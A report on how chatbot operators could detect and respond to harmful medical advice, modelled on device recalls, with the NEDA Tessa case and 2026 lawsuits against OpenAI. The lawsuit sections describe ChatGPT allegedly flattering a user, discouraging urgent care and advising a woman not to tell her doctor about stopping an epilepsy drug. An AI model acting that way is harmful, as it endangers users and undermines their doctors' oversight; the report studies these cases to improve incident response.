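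The FDA made it a Class I recall. Brusco (2024) reported the decision on 8 May, about seven weeks after Tandem began the recall. The FDA doesn't publish its reasons for choosing a class, but several of the six factors clearly support Class I. People had already been injured, all the users depended on insulin, and the worst possible outcome was death. The great majority of users had reported no injury, so a "reasonable probability" of serious harm can evidently be well below 50%.

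Some customers who had installed the repair, version 2.7.1, still found their pump batteries draining quickly. Tandem emailed them on 9 August and released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, almost five months after the first letter. An effectiveness check could have missed this problem because it measures whether customers received the notice and installed the update, and these customers had done both, so someone also has to test whether the update works.

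In autumn 2025, a similar defect in an app from Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, could shut the app down, causing users to miss alerts. Dexcom required users to download an update, MedTech Dive reported.

### Finding the cause

A new version of an app may remove the danger without fixing what allowed the fault to be released. Manufacturers in the US therefore have to investigate the cause of each event they report. In the EU, they must also send the authorities a final report with their conclusions and any corrective actions. They must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the device in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the cause. For software, this is a good reason to save the faulty version and its logs before installing a patch.

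Quality systems go beyond correcting the fault. They also include corrective and preventive action, which Veeva's *21 CFR Part 820* lists among the processes that the US rules cover. Suppose an app like Tandem's has drained a pump's battery. Sending out a new version is the correction. A corrective action changes what allowed the fault, for example by adding a test that runs the app and pump together for several days before each release. A preventive action would be to check for the same weakness where it hasn't caused trouble yet, perhaps in the Android version.

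A correction can also be the wrong remedy. In 2022 the FDA warned healthcare providers about a silicone breathing tube that could fail to ventilate patients. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers new advice on dealing with a blocked airway. The FDA classified the recall as Class I that September, but the tubes stayed in use until July 2024, when the manufacturer told customers to remove them. By then the company had received 77 complaints, some involving brain injury or death, according to the GAO.

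### Slow grades and missed users

The Class I grade is meant to show that a recall is urgent, but the FDA assigns it late. It took an average of 45 business days for recalls that began in 2020. By 2024 the average had fallen to 32, still more than six weeks. Companies have often written to their customers by then, but MedTech Dive notes that months can pass between a company's notice and the FDA's.

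To warn the public sooner, the FDA issues an "early alert" about a potentially serious recall before assigning the recall a class. The FDA says it started with a pilot in November 2024 and extended the alerts to all medical devices on 29 September 2025. In one case in the GAO report, the alert came three business days after the manufacturer started its recall. Issuing the alert first seems sensible, since the public mainly needs to know about the danger and the FDA can assign the class later.

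Medical device recall letters sometimes go to the wrong person, according to one of the articles the GAO reviewed. FDA officials also said some manufacturers thought it was enough to tell healthcare providers, when the agency wanted patients told as well. In a voluntary recall, the FDA can recommend changes to the company's strategy but can't require them. It can order a recall, but it has done so only four times, most recently in 1992, and officials told the GAO the process takes a lot of time and staff. When a company refuses to warn the public, the FDA can issue its own warning, though some of the groups the GAO interviewed said conflicting messages confuse people.

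Staff shortages weaken the later stages most. FDA officials said they often skip reviewing status reports and making in-person checks to concentrate on Class I recalls and the first steps of the process. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the company finishing its work, but it missed that target for 74% of the recalls it had closed. These delays do harm if patients avoid a repaired device because its recall is still open. The US health department, which oversees the FDA, agreed with the GAO's recommendation that the FDA plan its staffing. It said it would consider the GAO's other recommendation, to assess whether the FDA needs more power over recall strategies.

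The system also relies heavily on manufacturers to find and report faults in their own devices. They identified the problem in 96% of the recalls the GAO studied. That could mean they are diligent, or that the FDA finds few of the faults they miss or conceal. In 2023, an FDA inspector discovered that a warming blanket had burned patients and that its manufacturer had not reported the burns. The recall began in December 2024.

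### Recalls of AI devices

Some medical devices that contain AI have already been recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. Those devices had 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a device and a recall number as one event. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 to a delay or loss of function.

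Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k). That route doesn't require a prospective test on people. However, a few devices with many recalls can push up a count of events. By the study's estimate, 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, year and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from other companies (2.4 to 14.6). The researchers suggest that investors may be pressing companies to launch quickly. Public companies could also sell more units and so hear about more faults.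 A spokesperson for the health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of those within 458 days of authorisation. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Both studies had too few recalls to establish how much testing before launch would help.

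Lee and colleagues left out software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls, which they acknowledge as a limitation and which is the most important one for our purposes. If a company fixed a dangerous fault in a routine update, the device would count as never having had a problem.

### An assistant that updates centrally

The operator of an AI assistant can change the system prompt or the model on its own servers, whereas Tandem depended on tens of thousands of people installing an update. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about a day. The operator usually doesn't need to check whether users have installed the repair. But if other companies have built the model into their own products, changing one operator's system prompt leaves the others' unchanged.

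A working update stopped Tandem's app from draining the pump, but repairing an assistant doesn't help the woman with the cold, who already has her answer. An effectiveness check for an assistant would therefore have to count the people who received the dangerous answer and find out how many have seen a warning. (Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device is a separate question, but an operator can borrow the method either way.)

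The operator should also adopt the rule on malfunctions, so that it acts on a dangerous answer before anyone is hurt. The rule applies when a malfunction would be likely to cause serious injury if it recurred. Most adults who followed the paracetamol answer once would be fine, so an operator could honestly conclude that one recurrence probably wouldn't injure anyone, even if 50,000 people were about to get the same answer. The operator should therefore change the rule slightly, so that it applies when serious injury is likely among all the people exposed.

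An operator's fix for an AI assistant may also be incomplete, as Tandem's was, but the operator can test it far more easily by repeating the dangerous question before relying on the new version.

Central updates are easy, but they also let an operator fix a dangerous fault without anyone outside noticing. A device manufacturer that makes a correction to reduce a health risk has to tell the FDA what went wrong, how many devices had the fault and who received them. An operator could keep a similar record for each safety fix, including the faulty version and the dates it was in use. If a hospital reported an injury three weeks later, the operator could check whether the patient had used that version and whether other users still needed a warning.

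## What have chatbot operators done after harmful advice?

Operators can fix an assistant without telling anyone, so most public evidence of how they respond comes from users who went to the press or to court. The best documented case is Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). It drew three known complaints in about eight months before the charity took it offline.

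### Three complaints about Tessa

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, helped lead the NEDA-funded team that built Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The team wrote every answer in advance because it thought AI wasn't ready for these users. NEDA was Tessa's operator, and its vendor, Cass, ran the chatbot for it as a free service.

In October 2022, Tessa advised Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders association, to snack on fruit instead of "unhealthy" food such as chips. Ostroff considers such "diet culture" damaging to people with eating disorders, even though the advice sounds harmless. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the passage was soon gone, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

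The details of the second complaint, from early 2023, are much less clear. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said NEDA had notified his company of an answer outside its guidelines and that Cass had dealt with it right away. He gave no details, citing the privacy of the person who had asked the question. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she didn't know which incident he meant.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. The chatbot soon told her how to lose one to two pounds a week. It said to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also recommended calipers for measuring body fat and suggested where to buy them, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*.

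Maxwell described the exchange on social media. By her account, reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA officials publicly called her claims a lie, then deleted the post when she sent them screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa and reproduced the problem. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down until further notice and promised a complete investigation.

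The screenshots seem to have changed NEDA's response. It had denied Maxwell's account, but it withdrew the chatbot within a day of seeing the conversation, without waiting to find out the cause or whether anyone had been hurt. Maxwell was trying the chatbot out, and nobody had linked an injury to it.

NEDA withdrew Tessa while it was closing its human helpline, which had received calls from nearly 70,000 people the year before. Morris reported that Tessa was due to replace the helpline staff on 1 June. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate, and that Tessa was never supposed to offer the same human connection. NEDA still had a screening tool and a map of treatment resources, but people who wanted to talk to somebody had lost the helpline and then the chatbot.

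### The dispute over generated answers

A chatbot limited to prewritten answers shouldn't have been able to generate a diet plan. Rauws told NPR, the US public radio network, that Cass upgraded its systems in 2022 and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. He said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them.

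Both could be right, because a contract can allow new features without requiring the vendor to announce each one. NEDA would then have agreed to the upgrade in its contract without knowing that its chatbot could now write its own answers.

Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft also disagree about the snack advice. Rauws said it came from Tessa's prewritten script, whereas Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it and that it wasn't part of the original program. A dated record of every change to Tessa, like those device manufacturers keep, would probably have shown where the advice came from.

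The source of a bad answer determines whether a single fix is enough. Deleting a bad passage from a script ensures that no user will see it again. A generative model can express the same idea in many ways, so correcting one answer does little to prevent similar ones. The early 2023 complaint was, by Rauws's account, about a generated answer, so it was a reason to check the whole feature or switch it off.

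Someone who saw the first two complaints together might also have noticed that both concerned unsuitable answers from a service for a vulnerable group. A few test questions about food and weight would have been a sensible next step, and Conason's experience suggests that they would have exposed the fault. But Thompson couldn't identify the second complaint, so NEDA may never have compared the two.

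### Four lawsuits against OpenAI

In 2026 at least four lawsuits accused OpenAI of harming people through ChatGPT's medical or drug advice. The descriptions below are the plaintiffs' allegations unless another source is given.

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026 over his death from an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. They allege that GPT-4o gave him the personalised drug combinations that killed him, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026).

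OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, it said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that it had kept improving responses in sensitive situations. Retiring a version protects later users from it, but the statement leaves open whether newer versions give similar advice and whether the old one gave it to other people.

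Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued on 22 July over a pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lung's arteries) that had nearly killed him a year earlier. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT advised him to see a healthcare provider when he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024. His lawyers allege that it gave such advice less often as he used it more, and that by spring 2025 it was giving him treatment plans and supplement doses.

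In June 2025 Winters began having severe dizzy spells. ChatGPT allegedly told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. On 10 June he was so dizzy that he crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photo from the floor, and it explained how to get back to the chair but didn't tell him to seek urgent care. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". In July it told him that tenderness in his groin was probably nothing dangerous. He had the embolism on 13 July.

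His doctors thought that lack of movement had caused it, and one of them wrote that he didn't have dysautonomia. They also said that a series of smaller clots might explain his earlier symptoms. If so, some clots may have formed before he began spending his time in the recliner, and ChatGPT's worst error would have been keeping him from getting a diagnosis. Emergency staff had also reassured him. After a dizzy spell forced him to break off a church service on 8 June, they examined him and told him that he appeared stable.

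The lawyers allege that the day after the embolism, ChatGPT was helping Winters plan to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. A warning from OpenAI could therefore still have been useful after the injury.

According to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. His point about causation is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the allegation that ChatGPT talked a man out of going to hospital. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February 2026, five months before the suit. It rolled back the flattering update in April 2025, before the June conversations, so the rollback can't have prevented the answers Winters describes.

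David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 16 October 2026).

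Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took lamotrigine for epilepsy. After learning she was losing her job at Amazon, she worried that memory and speech problems would stop her finding another, and she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the drug. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off lamotrigine over about 25 days, then sped it up. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the alleged reduction as 400 mg a day to zero.

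Wan had seizures during the taper. ChatGPT allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. In the chat logs, she raised concerns about tapering at least 158 times, and ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

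She died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, the term used when someone with epilepsy dies and no other cause is found. Stopping an anti-seizure drug can bring on seizures, and frequent seizures raise the risk of such a death. But Harrison Dupré reported that Wan had been having near-daily seizures since around 2021 while on medication. In drug-safety terms, the taper is at least a "possible" cause. The court hasn't yet tested the claim that it contributed.

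### Did OpenAI notice before the suits?

The Winters complaint contains the most evidence on this point. Its statement of facts doesn't mention Winters, his family or his doctors reporting the answers to OpenAI, although hospital staff had noticed ChatGPT's role. About a year before the suit, Winters told his doctors that ChatGPT was his main source of medical answers, and his occupational therapists wrote in his records about "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT". If the staff had suspected a drug instead, they could have reported it to the manufacturer or the regulator.

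OpenAI might also have noticed the problem without a report. Winters's lawyers say the company scores every message for risk in real time, yet never blocked or ended any of his conversations. They argue that it could have, because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

This comparison is weak because a filter can detect song lyrics by matching text, but detecting bad reassurance about dizziness requires knowing what is wrong with the patient.

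Some warning signs were easier to spot. A monitor could recognise without a diagnosis that a man too dizzy to stand needs urgent care, or that a woman is coming off an anti-seizure drug without telling her doctor. In Wan's case, the pattern also recurred many times. She averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, so a monitor that judged each message alone could have missed what was obvious across several weeks. The logs contain her messages and ChatGPT's replies, but no record of whether anyone at OpenAI saw them.

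Long chat histories also make such faults hard to reproduce. If ChatGPT did advise Winters less and less often to see a doctor, a tester who asked his last question in a new chat might have got a good answer.

### The cases side by side

The table treats Tessa's three complaints as separate cases, because NEDA and Cass responded to each differently. A dash marks missing information.

| Case | Who noticed | Time to first response | Remedy | User contacted? | Findings published? |
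|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, October 2022 | Head of another association | "Quickly" | One passage removed | — | Only press interviews in 2023 |
| Tessa, early 2023 | NEDA, which told Cass | "Right away", according to Cass | One answer addressed | — | No details, for privacy reasons |
| Tessa, May 2023 | Maxwell, then a psychologist | Under 24 hours from screenshots to withdrawal, after an alleged denial | Whole chatbot withdrawn | Maxwell was in touch with NEDA; others had a public notice | Investigation promised; conflicting accounts in the press |
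| Nelson | Parents | Press statement after the suit, which came 11 months after his death | Version no longer available | — | — |
| Winters | Hospital staff, then Winters | Press statement within about a day of the suit, which came a year after the embolism | GPT-4o already retired | No contact described in the complaint's statement of facts | — |
| Rosenthal | Rosenthal | — | — | — | — |
| Wan | Parents | —; the suit came eight months after her death | — | — | — |

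The response times for Tessa and for the lawsuits measure different things. NEDA's runs from a complaint to when it took the chatbot down, while OpenAI's runs from an injury it may not have known about to a statement to reporters. The figures show how long a harmful answer can go without a public response when nobody reports it to the operator, but not whether NEDA would have handled the Winters case any faster.

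### How publicity and lawsuits distort the record

We can't use these cases to estimate how often operators respond badly, because the sample mostly leaves out problems that were fixed quietly. The first two complaints about Tessa became widely known only because the third caused a scandal and reporters looked into the chatbot's history. Other operators may have fixed many dangerous answers after a private email, and some may have done it well.

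Publicity can also affect how operators respond. NEDA had just drawn criticism for closing its helpline when Maxwell posted her account, and it might have acted more slowly on a private message from an unknown user. Google has removed AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, for some health questions after press criticism. It also removed its model Gemma from AI Studio, a site for developers, after a senator complained.

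Lawsuits mostly involve severe injuries to people whose chat histories survive and whose families can find a lawyer. They leave out people who follow bad advice, fall ill and never mention the chatbot, as well as the kind of near miss that device manufacturers have to report.

The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and Winters's case involved several hundred messages of medical advice. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents, so it isn't surprising that the two suits make similar arguments about GPT-4o's design. Parts of the Winters complaint also appear to come from other cases. One paragraph refers to a "fatal injury" in California, although Winters lives in Florida and survived. That is a reason to be careful with the complaint's general claims about OpenAI, but less so with the quoted chats, which OpenAI can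 check against its own records.

A lawsuit also gives OpenAI reasons to say little. The company may have investigated these conversations and kept the results private on legal advice or to protect the users' medical information. A short press statement is therefore weak evidence of what the company did internally.

All four suits are against OpenAI, which operates the best-known chatbot. According to OpenAI figures reported by ARY News, 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day. We can infer almost nothing about the rate of dangerous answers from four lawsuits among so many users. Other companies may be missing from the list only because they have fewer users.

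## Who receives the report, and who decides?

Scott Winters's occupational therapists noted in his medical records that they had doubts about ChatGPT's advice, but OpenAI was unlikely to see those records. An operator needs a way for people like them to report their concerns, and someone with the authority to act on those reports.

### Seven ways a flag arrives

Many assistants have a thumbs-down button under each answer. Pressing it takes a second and shows the operator which answer the user means. But people press it when they dislike an answer, and users often welcome dangerous advice. The woman with the cold got the answer she was hoping for, so if she rates it at all, she will probably rate it well. A user who trusts bad advice has no reason to report it until something goes wrong. A thumbs-down may also mean only that the answer was too long, so a separate option such as "this could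 hurt someone" would make dangerous answers easier to find.

A support message lets the user explain what happened, but it may arrive without the conversation, and the person who reads it may mostly deal with billing problems. Monika Ostroff's complaint about Tessa was easy to act on because she had screenshots.

Only an automatic monitor can report a mistake that no human has noticed. It is bad at catching errors that are stated calmly and fluently, because recognising them takes medical knowledge and often facts about the user. If it scores one message at a time, it can also miss a gradual danger such as Bowen Wan's alleged taper. Microsoft warns that many organisations haven't set up monitoring for AI failures and may first learn of a failure from social media or customer complaints.

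Clinicians can recognise bad medical advice, but they often meet the patient after the injury, haven't seen the chat and may not think to ask about it. Relatives see only what the user shows them. Both groups need a way to report a problem without an account. The operator may have to refuse to discuss the user's chats when a relative makes the report, but it can still accept the report and investigate.

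Journalists can get a fast response, as Google's removal of some AI Overviews suggests, but they choose striking cases and may have only a few screenshots. Lawyers may have the whole chat history, but they are the last to get involved. The Nelson, Winters and Wan suits were filed eight to twelve months after the death or injury. A chatbot operator could adopt the drug companies' rule that cases from newspapers and lawsuits are treated like any other reports. Its press office and lawyers would then pass these cases to the safety staff as well as drafting a reply.

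### Does a person read it?

It is unclear how often a person at OpenAI or Anthropic reads an answer that a user has flagged, or how soon. OpenAI has used ratings from users in training, but ratings can change a model without anyone reading the conversation.

Microsoft and Google describe how they handle major incidents, but these descriptions don't commit either company to having a person read any particular flag. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* mentions an incident response programme and says that reported issues inform the company's governance. Microsoft's security team uses AI to examine outputs in volumes too large for people to review. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety team, separates AI incidents, such as hallucinations and unsafe outputs, from cybersecurity incidents. It also calls for a "single-threaded owner", one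 person who leads the response.

A big company could probably manage to read every flag about dangerous advice. Each day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions. If one in 10,000 of them flagged an answer as dangerous, OpenAI would get 4,000 flags a day. If each flag took five minutes to read, 42 people working eight-hour shifts could read them all. The flag rate and the reading time are guesses. Software could put the most urgent flags first.

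### Guides written for security teams

Several organisations have published guides to AI incidents, most of them for security teams. These guides only partly apply to harmful advice because, unlike most security breaches, it usually doesn't involve an attacker.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes general guidance on computer security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an incident as something that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates the law or certain policies. In the paracetamol case nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything, so the answer would count as an incident only if it broke a law or one of the operator's own policies.

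The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes closer. It lists harmful outputs as a type of incident, includes the effect on patients and customers among its triage criteria, and recommends accepting reports from staff, users and vendors. But in its detailed workflow, responders start triage by confirming that they have a security incident and classifying it by type of attack. All six sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for particular incidents, deal with attacks such as poisoning training data. A reviewer who followed the workflow strictly could close the paracetamol flag at once because there was no attacker.

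OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a group best known for its lists of software weaknesses, defines an incident much more broadly, as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to an unintended or harmful outcome. One example is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a passenger the wrong rule for bereavement fares. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. OWASP recommends several reporting channels, including a phone number and an anonymous route. It puts organisations that find incidents through user complaints at the lowest of four levels of detection maturity. But the guide's detailed procedures cover only attacks on AI systems, their supply chains and outside model providers.

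Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) addresses malfunctions in its January 2026 guide, but the examples in the guide's summary mostly concern harm to the organisation using the AI, such as bad management decisions or a damaged brand.

The most useful guide for harmful advice is Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*. Microsoft adds dangerous instructions to the usual categories of incident and points out that wrong medical guidance is a different risk from wrong trivia, even if the same model produces both. It divides the response into three stages:

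- In the first hour, block the inputs known to cause trouble, turn on filters or restrict access.
- Over the first 24 hours, extend those measures to similar questions.
- Over the following days or weeks, fix the cause.

Microsoft wants teams to be able to take at least one containment step within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even before they know the cause. This demanding standard applies only once somebody declares the incident, so a flag could go unread for a week without violating the standard. The EU's urgent route for medicines has the same weakness.

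### What the operator and the developer can each do

When one company is both developer and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, a flag only has to travel between departments. When they are separate companies, each has part of the evidence and part of the power to fix the fault. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The complaint, the conversation, the system prompt and any documents the assistant retrieved | Changes to the model, flags from other operators, and conversations if its logs and contracts allow |
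| Can change | The system prompt, its own filters, the data sources and the memory | The model and its built-in safeguards |
| Can switch off | One topic or the whole assistant | The operator's access to the model |

The Coalition for Secure AI splits the duties in much the same way. It makes the developer responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, and the company that builds on the model responsible for prompts, its own filters and detecting incidents.

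Suppose the woman's assistant comes from a pharmacy chain using another company's model. The pharmacy could add a line about checking ingredients to the system prompt within minutes, but only the developer could retrain the model, and it might never hear about the flag. Sharing flags also helps reveal patterns. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than its customers because it can compare events across all of them. A model developer should have the same advantage in detecting bad advice. If five pharmacies each passed on one paracetamol flag, the developer would have a strong reason to suspect its model.

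The two companies need to agree on all this in advance. Nelson and colleagues recommend a contract that defines each side's duties, the flow of information and the authority to act, including whether the provider may deactivate a service immediately. For an assistant that people may ask about their health, the contract should require at least:

- notice of any change to the model, its safeguards or its features, before the change takes effect where possible (NEDA and Cass still disagree about whether NEDA knew that Tessa could generate answers)
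- a named safety contact at each company, with cover at night and at weekends
- a deadline for passing on serious flags, in both directions
- logs that record the user's message, the system prompt, the settings, the model version, any retrieved documents and the exact answer

The exact answer matters because asking the question again may not reproduce it.

A company that deleted all its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence long before suits like those against OpenAI were filed. But keeping every health conversation for years would be a serious privacy risk, and Microsoft advises companies to settle this conflict before an incident. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations fairly soon and keep flagged ones, along with the history of model and prompt versions, for several years. The version history needs no personal data, and if a user complains after the chat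 has been deleted, the operator can still compare the user's own copy with the version that was running at the time.

### Who can stop the assistant?

Switching off a popular feature costs money and annoys users, so the person who decides may face pressure to wait. Medicine, health software and software operations each have a named role for such decisions.

Every company with an EU licence for a medicine must have a **qualified person for pharmacovigilance**. This person lives and works in the EU, oversees the company's safety system and is the regulators' contact around the clock. EU rules require the company to give them enough authority to influence its safety work, but not the power to withdraw a medicine on their own, which is a decision for the company or the regulator. The qualified person still has influence over that decision because regulators know who they are and can ask what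 they advised.

Two NHS standards for health software in England rely on a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires manufacturers to have a clinical safety officer throughout development, while DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. At ELFT, an NHS trust in east London, the officer must sit on each system's change control board, which reviews deployments and safety events (ELFT, 2022). The system's owner chairs the board, so the officer has a say in changes but may not have a veto.

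Some officers also spend disproportionate effort on low-risk products and give high-risk ones only a cursory check, according to the consultancy 8fold Governance. For now, health bodies need only "have regard to" the standards, though new legal powers could make future versions binding, including on IT suppliers. Participants in focus groups NHS England held in 2025 identified AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. A general chatbot on someone's own phone would normally fall outside both standards.

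Software companies appoint an incident commander to run the response to an emergency. In Microsoft's view, the commander doesn't have to be the best engineer, but everyone must know who is in charge and what that person can decide. In a sample table of duties from the Coalition for Secure AI, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for that step, and legal staff only give advice.

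That is the clearest power of the three to stop the assistant, but it has limits. A commander is an employee whom senior executives can usually overrule. Nelson and colleagues note that leadership may keep for itself the decision to shut down critical services. OWASP gives the decision on a rollback or shutdown to another role, a "model governance lead". The coalition's table also makes the legal department accountable for external communications, so a commander could take the assistant offline but might need the lawyers' agreement to tell users why.

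So none of these roles guarantees the power to stop a product against the company's commercial wishes. An operator could get most of the benefit of such a power by making it easier to switch something off than to switch it back on. The on-call clinician or the incident commander could restrict a topic alone, but lifting the restriction would need written approval from both a clinician and an executive. The coalition's framework already includes leadership approval at key stages of recovery. Microsoft similarly argues that raising the alarm late can do far more harm than raising it unnecessarily.

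Restricting the assistant can also hurt people. Someone who asks about a child's fever at 3 a.m. may have no better source of advice, and a nervous clinician could block useful answers every week. A clinician acting alone should therefore be able to restrict only one topic for a limited time, perhaps 24 hours.

### An escalation ladder

The ladder below combines ideas from medicines, medical devices and software operations, and is not an existing standard. It applies to any flag about advice that might injure someone.

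| Level | Who acts | What moves the case up | Time limit | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First reading | Trained support staff at the operator | Someone is hurt, or following the answer could cause serious injury | 1 hour if the flag suggests injury or immediate danger; otherwise 1 day | This synthesis |
| 2. Clinical check | On-call clinician, with an engineer | The answer is dangerous and other users may be getting it | 2 hours | This synthesis |
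| 3. Containment | Incident commander, with the developer's safety contact | The first measure fails, or only withdrawal would remove the danger | 1 hour for a first measure; 24 hours to cover similar questions | Software operations (Microsoft) |
| 4. Decision on withdrawal | Senior executive, advised by the clinician and the commander | – | Told immediately; written decision within 3 working days | Software security (OWASP) for telling the executive; EU medicines for the decision |

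Two rules apply at every level. The time limit starts when anyone working for the operator, including a contractor, receives the flag, as it does for drug companies. If it expires without a decision, the case automatically moves up a level. These rules close the loophole in the limits from Microsoft and the European Medicines Agency.

The first two limits are short because some treatments, such as the antidote for paracetamol, work best within hours. If the woman's sister sends a flag at 8 p.m. on a Saturday, support staff read it by 9 p.m. and a clinician sees by 11 p.m. that both remedies contain paracetamol. The clinician can act on the woman's behalf straight away, and by midnight the commander has restricted questions about combining painkillers. The whole process takes at most four hours, but the woman may have taken the first double dose well before her sister noticed.

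For critical incidents, OWASP suggests stricter limits of under 15 minutes to contain the problem and under four hours to remove its cause. That makes sense for a stolen password, which a security team can cancel without outside expertise. For medical advice, a 15-minute limit would push staff to restrict topics before anyone had checked whether the answer was wrong.

The three-working-day limit at level 4 matches its source less closely. EU rules set that limit for notifying regulators of an emerging safety issue, not for deciding what to do about it. Three days is tolerable here only because any level 3 restriction stays in place until the executive decides, even past its usual 24-hour limit. If no restriction has worked, the executive should decide the same day, as NEDA did with Tessa.

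A small charity can't keep a clinician and an engineer on duty every night. For organisations with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a team of five to seven people who share the roles, with an outside firm covering nights and weekends. That firm would need access to medical advice as well as security expertise. A cheaper option is for the software to switch off a topic when a flag about it arrives out of hours, and for staff to review it the next morning. Pranksters could abuse this by sending false flags, so the operator might require a second flag or a match with a list of danger signs before the software switches off the topic.

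## How serious is one flagged answer, and will it recur?

The on-call clinician who receives the sister's flag about the two cold remedies has to judge how badly the advice could hurt somebody, and an engineer has to find out how many other people are getting it. Judging the harm takes minutes, but working out how often the answer recurs can take days, so the operator may need to restrict the topic before it has a reliable estimate.

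### Saving the evidence

Before anyone edits the system prompt, an engineer should save the logged answer with the prompt, settings and model version behind it, and the text of any retrieved passages, since a web page may change overnight. A log of single answers may leave out other things that the engineer should also copy:

- earlier messages in the conversation and any attached files
- the filters in force at that moment
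- anything the software supplied from memory about this user
- the time of the answer, and when and how the flag arrived

It is easy to lose track of which model version gave an answer. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, collected 222 answers from Meta's public chatbot in late 2024. Meta replaced the model partway through, so 15 of the answers came from an older version. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots through their public websites and could verify only the model name on the screen, not the exact version, system prompt or settings. A hospital that reports a bad answer can't see these details either, so only the operator and developer can save them. If the operator uses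 another company's model, it should ask the developer to keep the flagged version available for testing.

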